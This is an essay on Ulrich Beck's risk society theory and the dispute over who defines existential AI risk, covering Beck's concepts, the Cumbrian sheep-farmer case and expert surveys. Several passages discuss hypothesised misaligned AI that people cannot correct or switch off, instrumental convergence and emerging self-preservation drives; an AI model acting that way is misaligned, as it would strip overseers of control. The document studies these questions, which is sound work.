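# Ulrich Beck's risk society and the dispute over who defines AI risk

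## Beck's risk society and the dispute over existential AI risk

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) used the term "risk society" for a society whose central conflicts concern dangers produced by its own technical and economic success, such as radioactivity, pesticide residues in food and dying forests. Since 2023, politicians and scientists have argued publicly about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could become another such danger by causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Beck's theory bears on this dispute because he asked who gets to declare that a danger nobody can see is real, and where people make the decisions that create it.

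Beck grew up in Hanover, started a law degree in Freiburg and then studied sociology, philosophy, psychology and political science in Munich. After professorships in Münster and Bamberg, he returned to Munich in 1992 and stayed until his death. He also held posts in London and Paris. He made his name with *Risikogesellschaft*, published in 1986. *Gegengifte* ("antidotes"), published in 1988, describes how institutions jointly produce dangers for which no one is held responsible. He later extended his argument to the whole world in *World Risk Society* and *World at Risk*.

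In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Culver, Egner and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011) that Beck had conceived his book a few years earlier, so he was not responding to the accident. Burgess, Wardman and Mythen, in *Considering Risk*, call the timing fortuitous because Chernobyl made Beck seem prophetic. The German edition sold some 60,000 copies in five years, a total that almost no work of social science reaches unless it is required reading for students.

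Sales like that can make a theory look better tested than it is. In the preface of *Risk Society*, the English translation, Beck (1992) said that he was sketching, "without any methodological safeguards", a future that had only begun to take shape, and that this was not empirical social research. His theory offers a way of looking at the dispute over AI risk, but it can't be expected to settle how large the danger is.

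### Manufactured risk and reflexive modernization

A manufactured risk is a danger that human decisions and technology create, as opposed to one that comes from nature. Beck acknowledges that people have always run risks of their own making, but he distinguishes the older risks from the newer ones. Columbus's risks were personal. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on the fumes before they could drown, but people could smell that danger, and it came from too little hygienic technology. The newer hazards come from industrial overproduction, and people cannot sense most of them. Burgess and colleagues give the everyday example of antibiotic resistance, in which people take antibiotics too freely and the overuse breeds bacteria that the drugs no longer kill.

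Many manufactured risks begin as side effects that nobody wanted and that often nobody thought to look for. In 1974, chemists proposed that CFC, a coolant used in refrigerators, destroys the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFC had been discovered some forty-five years earlier, but no regulator could have weighed the danger in that time because no one knew about it. Beck (2006), who used CFC as an example, thought this predicament worse than the one Socrates described, because "we do not know what it is we don't know".

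Reflexive modernization is Beck's term for the process in which the side effects of modern institutions undermine those institutions. He mainly uses "reflexive" to mean that the process turns back on itself, though he sometimes uses it to mean "reflective". The British beef crisis is an example. In the 1990s industrial farming appeared to have produced a new cattle disease, BSE. The government kept assuring shoppers that beef was safe and tended to reject the possibility, later confirmed, that people could catch the disease. According to Burgess and colleagues, public mistrust grew with every reassurance, and close ties between government, science and the industry compromised all three. Families no longer relied on official assurances when deciding what to cook.

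Beck insisted that these shocks come from the success of modernization, not its failure. In his account, industrial society exits without a revolution, "via the back stairs of side effects". In the 2010 conversation that Culver and colleagues recorded, he added that even the best science keeps producing new risks, and that environmental problems are never only environmental because they set off conflicts inside institutions, movements and families.

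Beck saw movements that attack science and technology as part of reflexive modernization, not as relics of an earlier age. This part of his theory applies fairly easily to AI, since several of the people who have warned most loudly about AI are themselves computer scientists.

### Sharing out wealth, sharing out danger

In Beck's account, people in industrial society fought over scarce forms of wealth, such as income, schooling and property. Risks are plentiful and nobody wants them, so people fight to avoid them, deny them or define them away. This change is usually summarized as a shift from conflict over the distribution of "goods" to conflict over the distribution of "bads".

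Beck thought this shift from conflict over wealth to conflict over danger happens only under two conditions. Rising productivity and a welfare state must reduce material need, because hungry people will accept a lot of pollution in exchange for food. The productive forces must also grow until they release hazards on an unprecedented scale. He dated the beginnings of the shift in West Germany to the early 1970s, but in 1986 he still wrote, "We do not yet live in a risk society". The two kinds of conflict overlap.

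Danger also spreads differently from money. Norway and Sweden had hardly any heavily polluting industry but still lost trees to other countries' emissions. Beck wrote of a boomerang effect, in which the risks of modernization sooner or later strike the people who produce or profit from them. He granted that exposure to risk partly follows class and that risks open new inequalities between poor and industrial countries, though critics have often read him as saying that everyone suffers equally. Some people also gain from risks by selling protection, for which demand never runs out.

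Many sociologists nevertheless thought Beck had dismissed class too early. The historian Lawrence Culver illustrates this with climate change in his contribution to *Revisiting Risk Society*, noting that Bavaria is already planning for altered river flows and has the money to do it, while Bangladesh has far less to spend and some small island states may disappear.

Extinction would be the only risk exempt from this criticism, since it would leave nobody better off. This is an inference from Beck's argument, not something he wrote, and it covers only the catastrophe itself. Before a catastrophe, gains and dangers can be distributed very unevenly. ZME Science's *The warning signs are clear*, an article on the digital economy at large, complains that the dominant companies keep most of the benefits and push the risks onto everyone else.

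Another of Culver's objections bears more directly on extinction. During the Cold War, most of all in the Cuban missile crisis, many people believed that civilisation could end at any moment, and governments staged the danger with "duck and cover" drills for decades before Beck described the risk society as something new. This objection seems right, but it weakens Beck's chronology more than his concept, since a nuclear arsenal is a clear example of a manufactured risk. It also means that people feared extinction by technology long before they connected that fear to AI.

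### Existential AI risk and its critics

In Beck's account, a risk can exist even if the disaster has never happened anywhere. In EUROPP's *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck* (2014), an interview on a London School of Economics blog, he said that "a risk society is not about catastrophe, it is about the anticipation of catastrophe". Existential AI risk is entirely a matter of anticipation. Doctors could examine the victims of radioactive fallout and BSE, but human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to investigate it if it did.

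Existential AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The term descends from a wider notion of existential risk, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes as any risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bales (2025), following the philosopher Toby Ord, gives examples short of extinction: a collapse of civilisation from which no one recovers, or a dystopian dictatorship that never ends. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that kills millions is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors can rebuild.

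The classic argument for how a computer program might do such a thing goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, who suggested in the 1960s that an ultra-intelligent machine could design a still more intelligent one, which could design another, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. The end result would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at practically everything. If the goals of such a system differed from the ones its makers meant to give it (the field calls this misalignment), people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. That inability is called loss of control, whether or not anyone dies as a result.

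The argument moved from specialist circles into politics in 2023. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging world leaders, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) paraphrase it, to treat reducing extinction risk from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning before the European Parliament. Those who signed the Center's statement or an open letter earlier that year asking for a six-month pause in AI training included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run companies that build the technology.

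Opponents immediately objected that the warning drew attention to the wrong risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on risk assessment in public debate, cites a *Nature* editorial from the same year whose headline began "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues at more length that people overestimate the chance of an autonomous, armed AI wiping out humanity and massively underestimate the effects of existing algorithms on privacy, the spread of deepfakes, and the effects of social scoring. Other critics also point to the market power of the large technology companies and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. Some go further and treat talk of extinction as a political manoeuvre.

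These critics tend to conflate the claim that the extinction scenario is implausible with the claim that studying it takes attention away from people whom AI harms now. Someone could think extinction quite possible and still want regulators to begin with AI in policing, or think it far-fetched and see no harm in a few researchers studying it.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, assessed the plausibility of Good's chain by checking each link against the record of 2023 to 2025. He found no sustained self-improvement by AI, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. AI systems have kept improving since, and as of late 2026 the companies that develop them routinely use them to write and test code. That is still some way from an intelligence explosion, but it concerns self-improvement, the link on which the others depend, and a check that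 stops in 2025 cannot settle whether the chain is plausible.

Bareis and colleagues conducted the fullest survey of the academic side, searching two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024. They found 233 publications and read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and loosely related papers. Much of this work treated AI as a rival to human beings or tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Few papers examined infrastructure, politics or the power of the companies. The three researchers say openly that they want the debate to shift towards how societies embed AI today, so they are not neutral. Their sample also leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries where, as they acknowledge, most of this debate takes place, but the lack of sociology in the peer-reviewed work is still striking.

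### Beck in the study of AI

Sociologists have applied Beck to AI but said little about extinction. Some have studied the risk management frameworks that companies, standards bodies and governments now write for AI, using his point that industrial societies must keep the side effects of technology within what the public will tolerate. Such a framework reassures people that someone has the hazard under control, and so helps to legitimise the technology. Researchers who ask engineers and regulators about their daily work find mundane problems, such as someone using a model outside the range for which it was built.

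Sociologists have paid less attention than one might expect to the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by level of risk and bans the riskiest. Some of the existing work draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who asked whose decisions people attribute a possible harm to. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black and argues that certain AI technologies do not pose "risks" at all, because nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm. Beck had written much the same about nuclear and chemical hazards, because he thought the established ways of calculating risk fail for them.

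Work on digital risk uses Beck more directly. Curran (2017), in *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy*, discussed AI as a threat to employment and equality. He argued more broadly that digital companies innovate so fast that society confronts the changes only once they are in place, which limits what democracies can still decide. Beck himself told EUROPP in 2014 that "digital freedom risk" was among the most important modern risks. He was thinking of mass surveillance, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency. In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, he called it the most fragile global risk because freedom can be lost without anyone being physically hurt.

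Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society in the Context of Ulrich Beck's Risk*, comes closest to discussing loss of control, warning that AI could establish a "technological hegemony" over people and societies. But he describes people who rely on devices until their own abilities decline and they deal with machines instead of one another. Saponaro (2026), in *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, uses "Beck's lenses" to examine bias, discrimination and cultural dominance. Both literatures appear early on in the bibliography of *Man and Machine* (2013), on risk and trust in AI, which lists *Risk Society* and an article called "Existential risks". Very little published work has followed up on that pairing, and almost none applies Beck in detail to extinction by AI.

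Two of Beck's concepts help explain the dispute over existential AI risk. He used the term "relations of definition" for the rules about who may declare a danger and what counts as proof, and he thought that a hidden danger becomes a public risk only through these rules. He also thought that laboratories, firms and citizens' movements make many of the decisions that shape society, outside parliament, and he called this "subpolitics". The anti-nuclear movement is the obvious precedent for the AI dispute, since it used its own scientific arguments to break an official monopoly on expertise.

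The AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, funders, institutes, company staff and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, might be the successor to the anti-nuclear movement. But some of those who warn of extinction also build AI, whereas anti-nuclear protesters generally did not build reactors. This raises the question of whether the AI safety movement challenges established expertise or is becoming an expert monopoly, a group whose judgement alone counts as knowledge about the risk.

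## How experts turn a hidden danger into a recognised risk

Early in *Risk Society*, Beck argued that a danger such as radioactivity becomes a public risk in several steps. People cannot sense the danger, so scientists have to measure it. Someone then has to name a cause and judge the harm unacceptable, and rival parties fight over every part of the definition. Scientists are essential to this process, but in Beck's view they do not control it.

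### From a measurement to an accusation

People need what Beck called the "sensory organs" of science (theories, experiments and measuring instruments) to notice hazards they cannot sense. Some of these hazards may harm only the children of the people exposed to them. His model case was genetic damage from radiation. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, residents could feel nothing and had to rely on experts who made mistakes and disagreed. Beck called this reliance the knowledge dependence of risks.

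Beck argued that a finding of contamination becomes a risk only when someone explains it as a side effect of industry. In 1985 West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues reported that mothers' milk often contained DDT and other pesticide residues. The pesticides were no longer on sale, and the council could not say where the residues came from. Beck imagined a woman nursing her three-month-old son Martin in a flat in suburban Munich. Explaining the residues as a side effect of industry connects her with the companies that make farm chemicals, and with farmers whom European rules push into overfertilised mass production. The causal chain can be very long, since researchers had found DDT even in Antarctic penguins.

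Beck drew on the philosopher David Hume's argument that people never perceive causation itself and can only infer it. A causal claim therefore always stays somewhat uncertain, but a lot depends on who accepts it, because it affects who gets the blame. As long as West Germans blamed their dying forests on bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office, they treated the problem as careless forestry. Car makers and power companies had to defend themselves once the public blamed air pollution. People who argued over whether sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides did the damage were also arguing over which industry should pay.

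A hazard proven to cause harm becomes a recognised risk only when someone also judges the harm unacceptable. A toxicologist can estimate how many children will fall ill at a given dose, but cannot determine from toxicology alone how many is too many. Beck thought that the older question "how do we wish to live?" lies behind every such limit. He argued that people who call a development a catastrophe are partly saying that they do not want it.

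By this point many parties have a stake in how the risk is defined, and each promotes the definition that suits it. The nuclear industry can dramatise climate change, which makes its own hazards look smaller. Companies accused of causing harm hire scientists to point to other causes. Beck concluded from this that the social effects of a risk definition do not depend on whether it is scientifically valid. For example, customers can stop buying a product because of an accusation that later turns out to be false.

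Until someone establishes a risk, officials commonly make the mistake of assuming that there is none. Beck summed up this habit as "in dubio pro progress", after the legal rule that doubt favours the accused. When officials do admit the harm, they tend to call it a "latent side effect". They thereby concede that the damage is real but excuse the people who caused it, on the grounds that they could not have prevented a harm nobody had seen.

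### "There is no expert on risk"

Beck wrote that "there is no expert on risk" because defining a risk takes chemistry, medicine, law, economics and a moral judgement, and no discipline covers all of them. Someone can still be an expert on a particular hazard, such as lead poisoning. But scientists who present an acceptable level of exposure as a purely scientific result have also made a moral judgement without saying so.

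Beck described the resulting dispute as one between scientific and social rationality. Scientific rationality is how experts reason, in terms of probabilities and limits. Mythen's *Ulrich Beck A Critical Introduction* traces social rationality to everyday experience and people's values. When residents ask whether they should have to live with any chance of a disaster, engineers reply that the chance is very small, so the two sides are addressing different questions.

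Yet protesters cannot even detect the danger they fear without scientific arguments, and scientists rely on social expectations to decide which harms matter. Beck adapted a line of Kant's to say that scientific rationality without social rationality is empty, and social rationality without scientific rationality is blind. He also noted with some glee that risk researchers, whose job was to calm the public's "technophobia", owed much of their funding to it.

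The council's 1985 report contains an example of what Beck meant by empty. It stated that the population's exposure to lead "is not dangerous on average". Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. Suppose that 10 units of lead are dangerous, that nine people take in 5 units each and that a tenth takes in 50. The average is 9.5 units, which is below the limit, but one person in ten is taking in five times the dangerous amount.

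Beck granted that everyone's exposure might be close to the average, but the council needed to know this before it could reassure anyone. In its next sentence, the council mentioned dangerous concentrations in some children living near industrial sites, so it did divide people by region and age, but not by income or occupation. It also looked at pollutants one at a time, although people eat, drink and breathe them together, and residues that are trivial in any one food may add up to a harmful amount in the body.

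Better science could correct most of this. An epidemiologist can measure lead in the blood of smelter workers or of families in cheap housing, and can study several pollutants at once. But someone first has to suspect that these people differ from the average, and Beck complained that hardly anyone did. He found that the environmental movement also discussed pollutants without considering people, so he did not blame the council in particular.

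### The relations of definition

If nobody is an expert on the whole of a risk, a society needs rules about whose judgement counts. These rules are the relations of definition. In a 1995 book that Mythen quotes, Beck wrote that they "decide about data, knowledge, proofs, culprits and compensation". They determine who decides whether a product is harmful, which could be its maker, a public agency or the people who live with it. They also determine what kind of knowledge is admissible, how much proof is enough, who has to supply it and who compensates the victims.

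Changing the rules on who bears the burden of proof can change the outcome even when the chemistry stays the same. Suppose nobody can yet tell whether a pesticide causes a nerve disease. It stays off the market if the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe, but stays on sale if sick neighbours have to prove that it harmed them.

Beck compared these rules to Karl Marx's relations of production, meaning who owns the factories and who has to work in them for wages. The comparison implies that defining a risk is a form of power. In his 2006 lecture *Living in the world risk society*, he said that powerful actors can maximise risks for others and minimise them for themselves. He thought that each new catastrophe makes this power more visible, and he hoped that people would then demand a democratic say in how it is used.

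Mythen finds the term "notoriously slippery" and prefers to use it for a set of institutions, mainly governments, scientists, courts and the mass media. Beck's version is vaguer but probably more useful. The burden of proof can shift from the victim to the company without any change to the court itself, and that shift may matter more than who the judges are.

Mythen's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Beck showed how official bodies silence their critics but then treated the critics' claims as facts. Mythen's counterexample is a dispute between Greenpeace and Shell over how much oil was left on an installation that Shell wanted to dispose of. Greenpeace estimated around 5,000 tonnes and Shell around 50. Independent Norwegian inspectors found 75 to 100 tonnes. Greenpeace, which had little power over the rules, had overestimated the amount by a factor of fifty or more, and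 it apologised.

### Real dangers and staged catastrophes

Lead harms a child whether or not anyone has measured it. A realist holds that risks, too, exist independently of what people say about them, while a constructivist holds that people make risks by defining them. Beck wanted to be both, and in *Risk Society* he called risks "both real and unreal" because some damage, such as dying trees, is already happening, but people mostly act in response to damage they expect in the future.

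Beck later pushed the constructivist side further in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, where he wrote that "there is no ontology of risk". He meant that risks do not exist on their own, as things do, but are conflicts between the people who make a decision and the people who have to live with the consequences. A couple of pages later, however, he wrote about "the specific ontology of risk".

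Beck thought that dangers exist apart from what people say about them, and he argued with Luhmann over this. As Beck read him, Luhmann held that the economy, the law and science can each handle a problem only in their own terms, so environmental dangers fit none of them and hardly exist for society. On this reading, the protesters who talk about such dangers become the real source of trouble. Beck mocked this view with the slogan "Silence decontaminates!", because it implies that people could make a poison harmless by not talking about it.

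Beck is best read as saying that dangers exist whatever anyone says about them, but that a public risk, with its regulations, lawsuits and worried customers, exists only after people have defined it. This reading reconciles the two halves of his position, but he did not keep to it consistently, which makes his theory harder to refute than it should be.

Beck later used the word "staging" for presenting a future catastrophe so vividly that people act on it now. A climate scientist who publishes a map of flooded coastlines is staging a risk, even if the map is accurate. Beck argued that without images, symbols and mass media, risks "are nothing at all". He also borrowed the sociologist Joost van Loon's description of risks as "becoming real". Once a bomb goes off, that attack is no longer a risk, and the risk is now another attack or the loss of civil liberties.

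Beck gave the example of British police arresting men in the summer of 2006 on suspicion of planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. No aircraft exploded, but within three months the European Union had restricted liquids in cabin baggage, and millions of passengers put up with it. Governments can also stage safety. Beck mentioned ministers who jump into rivers or get their children to eat hamburgers to prove there is no danger. He thought this backfires because every later accident breaks the promise of safety.

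None of this helps anyone tell a justified warning from a scare. Beck saw this difficulty in the Iraq War, which the US government fought partly to stop terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. Nobody knew whether terrorists would obtain them, and Beck pointed out that doing nothing would also have rested on ignorance. He admitted that reason and hysteria become hard to tell apart in such cases, but he gave no rule for doing so. By 2009 he was writing that the war had spread the terrorism it was supposed to prevent.

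### Campbell and Currie's objections

Philosophers who work with a more conventional idea of risk reject this view. In *Against Beck*, Campbell and Currie (2006) call his criticisms of risk analysis "groundless". They accuse him of equating risk with the perception of it, distorting the use of probability, misunderstanding insurance and wrongly condemning acceptable levels of exposure to toxic chemicals. They assume that risks are real, that they depend on probability and harm, and that people can be mistaken about them. *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area* gives the usual formula, in which risk equals the probability of an event multiplied by the extent of the damage. A merchant with one chance in a hundred of losing a ship worth £50,000 runs a risk of £500. Beck denied that risk could be reduced to this product.

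The charge about perception is serious, because Beck did write that the distinction between real and perceived risks becomes blurred as dangers escape calculation. But if there were no distinction at all, nobody could be wrong about a risk, and Beck would have had no grounds to criticise the British ministers who called beef safe. His criticism assumes they were wrong about the beef itself, not just out of step with nervous shoppers.

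Beck could reply that he was describing politics. When scientists cannot calculate a danger, what people believe about it largely determines what governments do. This is plausible, and it explains why Europeans worried more about the climate after 2001 while Americans worried more about terrorism. But showing that beliefs have consequences does not support the much stronger claim that risks do not exist independently of what people believe. Campbell and Currie have good reason to object to that claim.

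Beck was half right about probability. He wrote that, strictly speaking, not even an actual accident can refute a forecast of safety. If engineers expect a plant to have one serious accident in a million years of operation, an accident next year does not contradict them, but it is evidence against their estimate. Suppose a hundred such plants each run for a hundred years. If the estimate is correct, the chance of any serious accident in those ten thousand years of operation is only about one in a hundred. An accident would therefore give good grounds to distrust the estimate, and a second would give better grounds.

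Beck also sided with those who feared nuclear power, writing that any probability is "too large when one accident means annihilation". But if any chance of annihilation, however small, outweighs everything else, the same argument rules out every alternative that someone can imagine leading to annihilation, leaving no options to choose from.

A technology that kills one person every year has the same expected death toll as one that kills a million people once in a million years. But society can carry on after one death a year, while it might not recover from losing a million people at once, so a person who treats the two risks differently has not misunderstood probability.

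The formula leaves out other things that people reasonably care about. A climber and a woman living beside a chemical works may face the same chance of the same injury, but only the climber chose it. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* also questions whether the standard model captures everything essential, and suggests that risk raises problems for ethics in particular. Someone can accept this without accepting Beck's claim that there is no ontology of risk.

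A society that banned every trace of every poison would have to give up many medicines and most of its industry. Beck's criticism of acceptable levels is stronger when he objects to how authorities set them, for one substance at a time and for a hypothetical average person.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who co-wrote the introduction to the English edition of *Risk Society*, studied people who had to live with such official judgements. In May 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl accident, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where farmers graze sheep on open fells. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* reports what the farmers said, in long interviews, about the scientists who came to advise them.

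Scientists and politicians first said the fallout would have negligible effects. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists confidently expected the ban to last three weeks, but after that the government extended it indefinitely. The restrictions covered more than four thousand British farms at the time, and about 150 farms in Cumbria were still under them when Wynne wrote several years later.

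The scientists had based their model on the wrong soil, alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically, so they expected sheep to eat contaminated grass once and the problem then to fade. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up again, and new grass carried it back into the lambs. Scientists took about two years to work out why the levels were not falling. Meanwhile, they had advised farmers to keep their lambs, and some who did lost their compensation because they had not sold within the official period.

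The farmers could not have measured caesium themselves, but they knew things that the scientists needed to know. They were advised to keep lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but every farmer knew that valley grass was scarce, and one said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce contamination in the sheep. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

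Farmers and scientists also disagreed about where the caesium had come from. The most contaminated farms lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex whose owners had been secretive about a reactor fire there in 1957, when it was called Windscale. Some farmers blamed Sellafield for all of the caesium. Scientists insisted that it came from Chernobyl, because the ratio of two forms of caesium matched Chernobyl fallout. One form decays faster than the other, so the ratio rises with age. It was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older Sellafield material. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

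Wynne disputed the belief, common among scientists and officials, that the public distrusts science because it does not understand it. He argued that people judge scientific advice by their experience of the institutions behind it, and that the farmers had good reasons for their judgement. The farmers' knowledge of sheep, grass and fences was also correct, which is awkward for Beck. If social rationality without science is blind, they should have had little to contribute beyond their values and fears. Wynne also found that many of them had privately doubted Sellafield for years before Chernobyl. This fits badly with Beck's account, in which the public trusted science well into the twentieth century and lost that trust as the new hazards appeared.

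Beck has several replies. The danger was as invisible as he said, and the farmers learned of it from people with instruments. Their case against the official account also drew on science, because they noticed that a map of caesium in vegetation did not match one scientists had estimated from rainfall. Beck also did not see lay people as merely passive. In a passage Mythen quotes, he wrote that they become "small, private alternative experts in the risks of modernisation". *Risk and the New Modernity*, a review of *Risk Society*, highlights his description of victims who "bang their heads against the walls of scientific denials" and learn from it.

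Beck's strongest reply is that the story illustrates the relations of definition. The farmers asked the Ministry of Agriculture for measurements taken on the high fells before 1986. The ministry sent figures from after the Chernobyl accident, and then older ones from the coastal plain. One farmer expected that anyone who blamed Sellafield for a grandchild's leukaemia would be asked "what evidence have you?" by the people who had chosen not to collect any. Wynne thinks that such farmers may have expected too much of science in an emergency, but those who decide what to measure still limit what others can prove.

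These replies save most of Beck's mechanism, but he has to give up the idea that scientists supply the facts and the public supplies the values. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical book review in Times Higher Education, suggests that he need not give up much more. The reviewer was unsurprised by the book's studies, apparently modelled on Wynne's, which found that local people struggled with the science and distrusted the experts. Perhaps the Cumbrian farmers were unusually well placed to spot the scientists' mistakes.

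Officials made the same kind of mistake again in Cumbria during the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. In May, they went up in helicopters to look for half a million sheep they believed were missing. According to a local person quoted in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic*, they were relying on old June figures, which naturally included many more lambs, and would not listen when people told them so. The army, by contrast, asked for someone who knew the farms and the farmers.

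Knowledge of this sort comes from years of practical work and is most reliable on matters close to that work. The farmers, for example, were right about the fences but only partly right about Sellafield. It is much harder to say who would have comparable knowledge of a danger that has not yet happened, such as existential AI risk.

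## Who defines existential AI risk, and what counts as proof

Scientists in Cumbria could eventually check their model against measurements of the sheep. Nobody can do that for existential AI risk, so people mostly estimate it by asking experts what they believe. The answer depends partly on who picks the experts and what someone has to know to count as one.

### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, ranging from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's answers and reasons and can change their own answers. This study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts who took part came from 37 countries, and 214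 of them completed all three rounds.

To qualify, people needed either at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a safety organisation, a government AI agency or a university, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. All but three met the first condition. The researchers wrote to people they had found through conferences and publications, asked them to suggest colleagues, and let others volunteer.

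The panel was largely Western. Of the 211 people whose region the study records, 43% were from North America and 36% from Europe, while two people were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. Of the 227 with a recorded employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, and twelve people worked for governments. Only nine worked for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, so these companies did not dominate the panel.

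Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming sensible and affordable precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Their estimate for misalignment fell by about eight points, to 9%.

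These figures estimate the risk of catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, rather than existential risk. A cyberattack that cost companies $150 billion and killed nobody would therefore count. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of these risks already cost more than that every year. They mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold nearer to 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The 18 figures cannot be added together because the same disaster might appear under several headings.

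Putting a million deaths, $100 billion and a worldwide dictatorship on the same level is a moral judgement, of the kind that Beck accused experts of presenting as science. Saeri and colleagues, however, acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths. Still, the panel could rate only the harms that the scale covered. The scale didn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, and the experts found that item so confusing that the researchers left it out of their charts.

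The team also warns that its figures summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The headline on the team's own summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is firmer, stating that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The next line includes the words "experts judged", but a reader in a hurry will take the figure as a fact about the technology.

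Beck asked who may declare a danger, and in this study the answer is fairly clearly specialists in AI risk. The panel rated members of the public among the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but vulnerability did not qualify anyone to join the panel. This hardly matters for the design of biological weapons, about which most people know nothing, but it matters more for job losses or discrimination, where the people affected may know things that the specialists don't.

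### Sceptics who have not read the literature

Machine-learning researchers who do not work on safety tend to worry less about existential risk than those who do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts to find out why. About two-thirds were academics. He used NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to find most of the people he contacted. Roughly one in ten of those he contacted replied. About ten of the 111 were safety researchers, most of whom had come through the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

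The table shows the share of respondents who agreed with five of his statements and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
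| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked respondents how well they knew technical terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Safety researchers regard this idea as basic, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

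The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated was −0.23. Squared, that is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. It also isn't clear which came first, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so some evidently had the idea without knowing the term.

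Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. He gave each respondent a short text to read. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the fear of misaligned AI, and another was an ordinary magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, one would expect Russell's text to have some effect.

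Field treats knowledge of the safety literature as part of what makes someone an expert on AI risk. He quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. The comparison is fair up to a point, since anyone who says that we can always pull the plug ought to know that safety researchers have a standard answer, even if they reject it. But a cybersecurity expert can break into a system to prove a flaw while the developer watches. Tests on present AI systems can make instrumental convergence more or less plausible, but they can't directly show what a far more capable system would do.

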